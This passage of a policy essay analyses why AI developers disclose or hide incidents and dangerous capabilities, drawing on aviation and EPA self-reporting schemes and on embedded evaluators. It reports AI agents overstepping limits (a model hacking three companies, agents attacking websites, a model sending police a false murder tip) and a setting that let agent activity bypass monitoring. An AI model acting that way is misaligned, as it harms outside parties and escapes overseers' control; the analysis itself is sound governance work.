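The voluntary practices also originated before Anthropic's report. The three agencies published them a week after it, and they could hardly have written ten detailed practices in that time. NIST had held a workshop on managing AI incidents in May, with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces this work to a federal directive in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Super Intelligence Force had been created five days before Anthropic called.

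The demand for immediate disclosure is different because the Philadelphia police made it within hours of Anthropic's report and cited the report as the reason. It is also the best test of how officials react to a disclosure rather than to the event itself. The State Department had twenty incomplete forms and the police had a tip with no name on it, but nobody seems to have connected either with Anthropic until the company did. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the police would probably have had nothing to respond to that week.

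Anthropic's disclosure led to bad publicity and the work of remedying any harm, and it may have brought compulsory reporting closer. But a duty to report incidents would add little burden for a company that already reports them, and more for a rival that had been keeping quiet. This is a mild ratchet, and a developer that discloses anyway might even welcome it. Clayton's remark about responsibility would worry a developer more, because liability for everything a model does could be expensive.

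The officials' anger about delay creates a less obvious problem. The table splits each delay into the time the company took to discover the incident and the time it then took to tell the people affected or the public. The figures for Australia, Google and Philadelphia draw on both Fischer and Presta and TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, and some are approximate.

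| Incident | Before discovery | From discovery to telling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 7 to 9 days | up to 11 days | up to 20 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | about 54 days | about 30 days | 84 days |
| Three companies (Google) | about two months | nearly two months | about four months |
| Philadelphia tip (Anthropic) | 72 days | 7 to 11 days | 79 to 83 days |

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable, but Anthropic didn't know about the tip for nearly all of that time. The company found it when it identified a batch of old incidents in late September. If it had never looked, it would not have had to apologise for the delay. Officials who judge a company by the age of an incident, instead of by what it did after discovering it, give companies less reason to search old records, much as compulsory disclosure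 discourages testing in Polinsky and Shavell's model.

The police have a good argument too. A company that faces no criticism for slow detection has less reason to monitor its models, and a false tip does the city the same damage whether or not its sender knows about it.

### Signs that developers hold back

The Google case is the strongest evidence against the idea that developers disclose incidents unprompted. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Google may have informed the three companies earlier, and a company can have good reasons to investigate before it publishes. Even so, it looks as if Google would have preferred not to disclose the incident publicly.

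There may be many more such cases. Writing in TechRadar, the chief operating officer of a security company counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. From his own tally of company reports and documented instances, he says the real number is probably over 80. He gives no list, and he sells protection against such actions, so the second number is little better than a guess.

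Developers have also released models without the usual safety report. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI published no equivalent for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In February 2026, as Gallagher describes, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 and reported a score of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project, a watchdog, asked about them, a spokesperson first said that the earlier evaluations applied, and then that Google had done more. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that users had already been using that model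 for a week.

When a report is missing, outsiders, like the investors in Dye's model, can't tell whether the developer tested and disliked the result, didn't test, or thought the rules didn't apply.

Grok 4.1 Thinking, which xAI released in November 2025, scored 49% on MASK, a test of lying. xAI had set a 50% limit for that test in August, six months after its own deadline for publishing a framework. Gallagher calls the score an honesty rate, apparently by mistake, since xAI's model card lists it as a dishonesty rate. The score is just inside the limit only if it measures dishonesty.

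A score so close to a limit raises suspicion because a company can get one without changing its model. Suppose a model lies, on average, on half of a test's 1,000 questions. By luck alone it would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time. If its developer ran the test three times and reported the lowest result, the chance would rise to about 62%. Nothing suggests that xAI did this. One result can't show whether a company manipulated its score. Stronger evidence would be scores from many models clustered just under a limit, with few just above it.

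xAI's other results argue against concealment. Grok 4 had scored 43%, so the company published a number showing that its newer model was more dishonest. It had also published the 71.9% score for its coding model. A firm that wanted to look safe by hiding results would have started with that one.

### Signs that they speak up

OpenAI was similarly open about GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. It acknowledged on page 29 of the safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and critics used this as part of their evidence. In September Anthropic published 154 pages on nine months of misuse of its models. The companies published these documents knowing that they gave officials plenty of material for stricter demands.

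That same month OpenAI set itself a deadline for disclosing safety incidents. The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026) puts the deadline at six to twelve days and mentions six newly disclosed incidents. If the deadline runs from discovery, the Medicare notice would have missed it by more than two weeks, while Anthropic's notice to Philadelphia would have met it. The pledge is voluntary, so it has the same weaknesses as developers' other promises to themselves. But outsiders can spot a missed deadline more easily than a misjudged capability, at least once the incident becomes public.

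Several developers have also asked for compulsory rules. In a March 2025 response to a White House consultation, Anthropic said developers should have to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Google, responding to the same consultation, warned against "overbroad disclosure requirements" and asked for a federal framework to replace state laws, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. In the second week of September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills. Governor Newsom signed two of them the next day, creating what AI Central describes as the first state framework for independent AI audits.

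On June 10 Anthropic called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. Two days later the government blocked two of Anthropic's. The company objected that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, and according to LBC it said the action didn't follow the principles of fair, fact-based regulation. Its position is consistent with wanting a power that officials can use only under known rules and with stated reasons, though a cynic would call it hypocrisy. A power limited in that way would be much closer to commitment than the one used against Anthropic.

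### Other reasons to speak

A developer may disclose for reasons that have little to do with trust in its regulator, and those reasons predict different behaviour once circumstances change.

Publicity is the obvious motive for disclosure, and it can explain announcements about capabilities. A model too dangerous to release sounds like a very good model, and both Mythos and Astra brought their makers a great deal of attention. But publicity doesn't explain why Anthropic disclosed that its model had sent a false murder tip to the police, in a report published late on a Friday, when it was unlikely to attract much attention.

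Developers' expectation that incidents would be discovered anyway explains more of the disclosures, but not all of them. One company attacked by OpenAI's agents had already made the attack public. Outside researchers were also looking for incidents, and Transluce, an independent laboratory, documented a failed attempt by agents apparently linked to OpenAI to attack the US Department of Education's website. But if developers disclosed only what others were about to find, almost every disclosed incident would involve a victim. By TechRadar's count, only about half of the 30 accounts described incidents that reached an outside party. The rest stayed within the companies, where developers could have kept them secret fairly safely. The October forms were also unlikely to come to light, for the reasons given above.

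Fear of liability may lead companies to report incidents early but with few details. American computer crime law requires proof that somebody accessed a system intentionally, so Fischer and Presta think companies mostly bear no responsibility when an agent acts by itself. CNA reports that prosecutors could instead argue that a company had recklessly allowed the misconduct. A company that hid the incident would look worse in such a case. But Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, observes that a candid report sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

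Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may also explain some of the timing of its October report, since it filed its prospectus later that month. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus leaves out important problems, so Anthropic's lawyers had a reason to want old incidents disclosed. This is an inference from the dates, and the company would have had to tell the State Department at some point anyway.

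AI Central offers the most cynical explanation of the calls for regulation. It argues that large developers can afford the lawyers and compliance staff that audits, embedded evaluators and a legal duty of care require. Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to use may have no central organisation for an evaluator to sit in. AI Central adds that none of the proposed remedies deals with the engineering decisions behind the Hugging Face attack. The compliance argument is Puller's point about raising rivals' costs, and it has some support. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, noted that the testing rule Anthropic wanted wouldn't change much for the company.

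However, large developers had this advantage long before September 2026, when OpenAI was still opposing the California bills, so something else must have changed its mind. Most likely, it had come to expect some kind of regulation and wanted a say in it. A national law would also spare it from complying with a different law in each state.

If that is right, the political calendar gives developers a growing reason to be open, because a developer that expects a strict rule whatever it says gains little by staying silent. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that after the November elections Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and he sees indications that compulsory incident reporting might have a supermajority in Congress. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the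 Senate.

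## How can a regulator learn from disclosures without punishing them?

A regulator that wants developers to speak freely can promise to limit what it does with their information. But stronger promises leave it less able to act when the information is alarming.

*From Principles to Rules* gives regulators a reason to promise little. It compares broad principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test models by a set procedure. Specific rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter therefore recommends that governments start mostly with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, build their own expertise and write more specific rules later. A regulator that had promised in early 2025 to leave its cyber rules alone for two years would still have been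 bound by that promise in August 2026, when OpenAI announced its finding about Astra.

The recommendation depends on several stated assumptions, including that regulators have limited expertise and poor access to information, and that developers can handle uncertainty about the rules. But a developer may handle the uncertainty by telling officials less, which would leave them without the information they need to turn principles into good rules.

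Regulation can also go wrong when developers don't disclose enough. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, writes that governments used to learn about a powerful new model from the company's blog post. He thinks such surprises could have led to overreaction and "miscalibrated clampdowns". Early information doesn't guarantee a calm response, though. The American government had reportedly helped to test Fable before blocking it.

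### A promise to those who come forward

In the earlier example, a developer that discloses a dangerous ability gains 11 but raises its expected loss from a strict rule by 25.2, so it stays silent. The chance of a strict rule is then 0.32, because outsiders discover the ability three times in ten, which raises the chance to 0.6, and the chance is 0.2 if they don't.

Suppose officials promise to go easier on developers that come forward, cutting the chance of the rule after a disclosure from 0.6 to 0.35. Developers they catch hiding something still face a 0.6 chance. Disclosing now raises the chance only from 0.32 to 0.35, so the developer loses 0.9 × 0.03 × 100 = 2.7. It still gains 11, so it discloses.

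The chance of the strict rule is then 0.35, compared with 0.32 when the developer stayed silent. Officials who promised restraint impose the rule slightly more often than they would have with complete freedom, and they always learn about the danger, instead of only three times in ten. They could have promised less restraint, since any chance below about 0.44 would have been enough to get the developer to disclose.

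The result depends on several assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time.

| Case | Gain from disclosing | Saving from silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 11 | 25.2 | Silence |
| Promise to developers that come forward | 11 | 2.7 | Disclosure |
| Same leniency for developers that officials catch | 11 | 9.5 | Disclosure |
| Developer sees only an even chance that officials keep the promise | 11 | 14.0 | Silence |
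| Outsiders would never find out | 5 | 13.5 | Silence |
| Strict rule would cost 500 instead of 100 | 11 | 13.5 | Silence |

Trust matters most, because the promise works only if the developer believes there is at least a 63% chance that officials will keep it. The promise also works poorly for near-misses, which outsiders hardly ever discover. To hear about those, officials would have to promise at most a 26% chance of acting on a report, which is close to promising to do nothing.

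When a developer would have come forward anyway, the promise lowers the chance of a strict rule from 0.6 to 0.35 and officials learn nothing extra. If more than about 11% of developers with a dangerous model would have come forward without a promise, the promise makes strict rules less common overall. Several developers did so in 2026, so the true share may well be higher. Officials would then be accepting weaker rules in return for more information. That can still be worthwhile, because they can use the information to warn likely victims or help software makers fix flaws, neither of which requires a new rule for the developer.

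The promise also encourages testing. If the model is dangerous, a developer that never tested it can expect to lose 28.8 from a possible strict rule. Without the promise, a developer that tested would stay silent and expect to lose 34.8, so it would rather not test. With the promise, it tests, discloses and expects to lose 26.5, not counting the cost of the tests.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

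American aviation officials have made promises like this for more than half a century. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for flying and punishes people who break them. Its circular *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) granted immunity to pilots, controllers and others who reported near collisions between aircraft. The study was due to last a year, but the FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended the policy until December 31, 1971. The immunity ended that day, according to the agency's official chronology, as quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007).

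The FAA had kept its word, but it lost the pilots' trust over its handling of a study's data. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun 1980), contributors to the study believed that the agency had not shared the data with them and had manipulated or left out some of it.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had told other airlines. The following April the FAA set up a general hazard-reporting programme. Most aviation organisations opposed it, and Eisenbraun writes that the agency ran it for about a year without result.

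The FAA then asked NASA, which can't fine a pilot or suspend a licence, to act as an "honest broker" and receive the reports instead. The aviation organisations agreed to recommend the scheme once the FAA also agreed to keep the names of airlines and the makes of aircraft out of the database. The scheme began in 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Under the current rules in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA first checks each report for crimes and accidents, and passes any such reports to the authorities with the names included. It removes identifying details from the rest and returns a stamped strip to the sender as proof of filing. The FAA may not ask NASA who filed a report or use the reports in enforcement.

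The FAA can still learn about a violation in some other way, for instance from a controller. It may then record a violation against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if all of these are true:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't reveal that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
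- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Filing a report removes the pilot's expected penalty, the dF term in the disclosure condition. If a pilot has a 0.3 chance of getting caught and a suspension would mean a loss of 20, filing is worth 6. It adds almost no risk, because the FAA never sees the pilot's name. Linda Connell, who ran the scheme at NASA, told General Aviation News (2012) that prosecuting people after asking them to open up would have doomed it from the beginning.

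The obvious objection to immunity is that it protects people who deserve punishment. Under the FAA's original terms, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who had reported nothing. The FAA believed this kept it from enforcing its rules properly, and in 1979 its administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to end what he called "blanket immunity". Pilots' organisations protested, a congressional subcommittee took an interest, and Bond compromised. Today, only people who can prove they filed a report escape the penalty.

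The scheme has lasted more than 40 years under the narrower promise, which suggests that it never needed to protect everybody. The promise was believable partly because the people the FAA regulates were able to force it to back down, though that can also make Bond's retreat look like capture. The ban on using reports in enforcement is now in a federal regulation, so it is harder to change than the waiver of penalties, which appears only in an advisory circular that, by its own terms, doesn't have the force of law.

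Evaluators concluded in 1979 that the scheme had increased the flow of safety information, as its founders intended. The aviation community told them it had significant safety benefits, while the FAA's answers were largely negative. Reports led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery when wet, and led mapmakers to correct charts. These are good signs, but nobody can say how many accidents the scheme has prevented.

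The FAA promises not to punish the person who reports a hazard, but it can still act on the hazard. Laffont and Tirole's model would require a much broader promise, to ignore everything the regulator learns. The FAA's promise may be too narrow for an AI developer, which often fears a new rule more than a fine for the old mistake. Anonymity would also protect developers less than it protects pilots, of whom there are thousands, because officials could often guess which of a handful of developers had filed a report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends removing names from the versions that go to other developers and outside experts, though not from those that go to government, and acknowledges that readers may still recognise a developer from the tests it describes.

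Another aviation scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, doesn't depend on anonymity. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that a committee from the FAA, the airline and the employees' side reviews each report. If all three accept it, the FAA generally takes no action against the person who filed it, and the committee usually works out how to prevent a repeat. If they reject it, the person may face enforcement. An AI developer could report to a similar committee under its own name, but it would have to file before knowing whether the committee would protect it.

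### Companies that report their own violations

The best-studied promise to companies is the EPA's Audit Policy, issued in 1995 and revised in 2000. The EPA drops the part of a fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation if the company finds the violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days of discovering it, corrects it promptly and takes steps to prevent another. If the company had no systematic checks but meets the other conditions, the agency drops 75% of that part. In both cases, the EPA can still recover whatever money the company saved by breaking the law.

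The policy excludes repeat violations and violations that caused serious harm. It also excludes violations that a company reports only after an inspection or a lawsuit has made discovery likely, so a company can't wait to see whether anyone notices and then claim the benefit.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to use the policy to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for the violations they disclosed. So both the threat of enforcement and the promise of immunity seem to matter, as the disclosure condition suggests. In a 2011 study, they found that after companies reported themselves, their compliance improved and the EPA directed its enforcement at other companies. This is the opposite of a ratchet, because companies that revealed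 bad news got less scrutiny. But those companies chose to take part, and some may have been about to improve anyway.

*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies reported under the EPA's self-audit policy were typically minor compared with those the agency found itself, and many concerned paperwork. A company has little to lose by admitting that it filed a form late. The policy may therefore be least effective at revealing the most serious violations.

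The EPA's 21-day deadline runs from discovery, so a company can search old records without having already missed it. The FAA's deadline can also run from the date when the person *should* have known. This addresses the Philadelphia police's complaint about slow detection, because under such a rule a company that hardly monitors its models would not be able to delay the deadline for long by not knowing.

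*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour for AI developers, modelled on those in environmental and financial regulation. This is a legal promise that taking part in the reporting scheme won't make them liable. It wouldn't protect them from the strict rule in the disclosure condition unless lawmakers also limited how officials could use a developer's report when writing rules for that developer.

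### Time to adjust

Officials can also make the rule as strict as they like but delay it for the developer whose disclosure prompted it. This reduces K, the cost of the rule to that developer. In the example, suppose a disclosure still leads to a strict rule with probability 0.6, but the rule applies to the discloser only from halfway through the next period. The discloser's expected cost falls from 54 to 27, which is less than the expected cost of 28.8 from staying silent. Any delay longer than about 47% of the period would be enough.

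For a dangerous capability, a delay would be perverse, because the one developer known to have a dangerous model would get the longest time without the required safeguards. A delay makes more sense when a developer has shown that a safeguard is cheap. That developer already has the safeguard and fears the next demand. Officials could require the safeguard of everyone and promise not to raise that particular standard for two years. American carmakers accepted tighter emission limits in the late 1990s partly because the EPA offered them stable rules, so such a promise can win concessions.

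If officials instead publish the requirements for each capability threshold in advance, a developer that reports crossing one faces a known rule rather than an uncertain and possibly very expensive one. In the example, suppose a developer that reports must meet the known requirement, while a silent developer must meet it only if outsiders find out. The developer reports if the requirement costs less than about 17. Anthropic's experience with its pledge to pause suggests that this limit is severe.

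Advance notice can make a requirement easier to meet. The Carnegie Endowment primer notes that a company that expects its models to reach a threshold in a certain number of years can plan its hiring and research around that date. It cites Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready for level 3. Rules that apply only once a model reaches a threshold may also keep political support longer. People who expect dangerous models soon and people who doubt they will ever come can support the same rule, because it imposes little burden unless the capability appears.

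Officials still need to measure the capability, which is difficult. For weapons, the ideal experiment would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the AI model, and see whether they could build and release the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but the Carnegie primer describes substitutes that range from laboratory work on a harmless organism to simple quizzes. In another substitute, a human expert plays the part of a future model by advising novices over a chat service, and researchers then turn the conversations into automated tests.

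Most tests in 2024 were simple. A model that does badly on an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may only have memorised similar questions. Some companies have dealt with this by acting when a model comes *near* a threshold. That protects the public better, but developers bear the burden sooner, which gives them a reason to look less capable even earlier.

### Rules that don't depend on one developer's report

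A developer has less to fear from its own disclosure if officials base their rules on data from the whole industry. Suppose there are five developers and each one's report has a fifth of the influence it had before, so that a disclosure raises the chance of a strict rule from 0.2 to 0.28. What a developer saves by staying silent then falls from 25.2 to about 5, which is small enough that it discloses. Industry-wide data works like the group target in the envelope experiment, where people hardly held back until they could talk to one another. Developers talk to one another a good deal, so they may still hold back.

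Officials also learn little from the industry average when one developer is far ahead of the rest. They could instead rely on information that a developer can't make look better by testing less. Belfield suggests that before a training run, companies could share the expected dates, the computing power, a description of the data and the capability they predict. These four details should be consistent, because researchers can estimate a model's ability from its computing power and data, and a mismatch would prompt questions. Companies may consider some of this commercially sensitive, so he suggests giving certain details only to trusted bodies such as the home government.

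*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also proposes sharing developers' safety information only with developers that contribute their own, which would raise b, the immediate gain from disclosing. Developers could also pay a deposit in advance and get it back in stages for reporting in good faith. If a developer caught hiding a capability forfeited a deposit of 60 on top of the penalty of 20, the left side of the condition would rise to 5 + 0.3 × 80 = 29, enough to make it disclose. But developers would have to agree to pay the deposit, and those with the most to hide would be the least willing.

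Compulsory reporting doesn't need developers' agreement, but a penalty for concealment deters less when discovery is unlikely. If outsiders would discover a near-miss one time in twenty, then even with the promise in the example, the penalty for hiding it would have to be at least 134, which is more than a developer would lose under the strict rule itself. For dangerous abilities with a 0.3 chance of discovery, the promise works without any penalty. Officials who combined a duty to report with a promise to reporters could therefore set much lower penalties, which would also discourage testing less.

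Developers that face heavy penalties may report everything, including trivia, and bury the important cases. Aviation has long had this problem. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of the reports sent to NASA end up in the database. NASA has specialists screen every report, looking first for urgent dangers. Eisenbraun writes that in the scheme's early years they tried to telephone the senders of about 16% of reports for more detail, and reached about 70% of those. An AI regulator would need staff who could do the same with much more technical material.

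Accurate reports can also mislead, because they cover only what people noticed and chose to send. A rise in reports could mean that incidents have become more common or that developers have become more willing to report them. Aviation officials mainly use reports to find hazards, which can take only one report. An AI regulator that ranked developers by their number of reports would penalize honest reporting. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends penalties for careless or deliberate misreporting, and approved auditors who could help detect it.

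### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator who works inside a company may find problems that the company has hidden or missed, which raises d, the chance of discovery. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to what its own employees have. In the March 2026 pilot, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found several previously unknown weaknesses. For example, changing one setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring altogether. Anthropic fixed another flaw within 24 hours of METR finding it.

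METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then went inside OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They stayed six days instead of the planned two. They couldn't query the model involved, and the attack was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

How much a regulator learns depends on what happens to the findings. Charnock and colleagues distinguish four levels of publication:

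1. The evaluators publish nothing.
2. They announce only that an assessment took place.
3. They publish a summary of their findings.
4. They publish a detailed report with the evidence.

A contract may also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the visit. Suppose evaluators notice nine out of ten dangerous abilities that a developer hides, and half of those findings reach officials. This raises the chance of discovery from 30%, the chance that outsiders find out, to about 62%. The developer in the earlier example would rather disclose the ability itself once the chance passes 55%. If the contract lets the developer block the findings and the evaluators are not allowed to go to officials, the chance stays at 30%.

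Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Developers could remove a narrow range of sensitive information, but not findings that merely look bad. The evaluators would state whether the removals affected their conclusions. In practice, the rules have been looser. OpenAI, for example, had the right to remove any non-public information other than an agreed description of the visit's scope and terms.

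Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, evaluators would take serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and to government only in exceptional cases. This lets the developer fix a problem before any official hears about it, as Anthropic did in March, but it also delays the regulator's learning. Charnock and colleagues admit that developers may be less willing to take part if evaluators can report them to the government, so the disclosure problem returns when a developer decides whether to let evaluators in. A developer that can choose the timing may invite them when it expects a good result, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer evaluators to be there continuously.

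Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. Regulatory capture usually happens this way, and other industries have ways to limit it. America's nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant and rotates them. Bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI, along with reviews by colleagues who aren't based at the company. They concede that rotation loses knowledge of a developer's systems. They also note that few people have the expertise, so banning everyone with past ties to a developer wouldn't be practical.

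The law can discourage openness too. A court may be able to demand an internal document once a developer has shared it with an evaluator, so developers have a reason to withhold such documents. Evaluators may also soften a report if they fear a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues recommend a contract in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed limits and the evaluators keep their rights as whistleblowers.

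### Rules that can only be relaxed

The strongest commitment of all would be a rule that officials can never tighten. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider this for AI chips with a built-in processor that makes them follow an agreed set of rules. If owners could refuse updates, they would install only those that gave them more freedom, so the rules could only become looser. (Aarne and Petrie call this a "ratchet", although it turns the opposite way from the one in the ratchet effect.)

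If a rule can't be tightened, a developer can disclose anything without fear of a stricter one. In the condition, q1 can't rise above q0, so the developer no longer saves anything by staying silent. But officials who learned about a new danger couldn't restrict it, and they couldn't force owners to fix security flaws in the original rules. Aarne and Petrie think this is often unreasonable, since it would be better to start with loose rules and add restrictions when evidence confirms a risk.

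A regulator might be able to learn from disclosures without punishing them if the rules start out very strict, perhaps after a disaster has convinced everyone that the danger is real but left them unsure how large it is. The rules would ban all large computing jobs, then allow particular kinds as they were shown to be safe. Developers would have a strong reason to give officials evidence, because the ban would stay in place without it. They would still choose their most flattering evidence, so officials would have to pick the tests themselves or see all the results.

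Officials might also hesitate to relax a rule they could never restore. Suppose allowing some use of AI would bring a benefit of 20, with a 10% chance that it turns out to be dangerous. If officials could reinstate the ban after the first signs of trouble, the harm would be limited to 50, so the expected harm would be 5 and they should allow the use. If they couldn't, the harm might reach 300, so the expected harm would be 30 and they should refuse. Better methods could also make computing jobs below the original size limit dangerous, and officials would have no way to lower the limit.

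Aarne and Petrie's main proposal for these chips lies between full commitment and full discretion. A few major states or groups of states would all have to approve any change to the rules, so no government could tighten them alone. Each version would expire after perhaps three months, and a majority could extend it if the group disagreed about a new one. This would give developers some protection from a sudden reaction to a disclosure, but it would also let the most risk-tolerant member veto any new restriction, however worrying the disclosure was.
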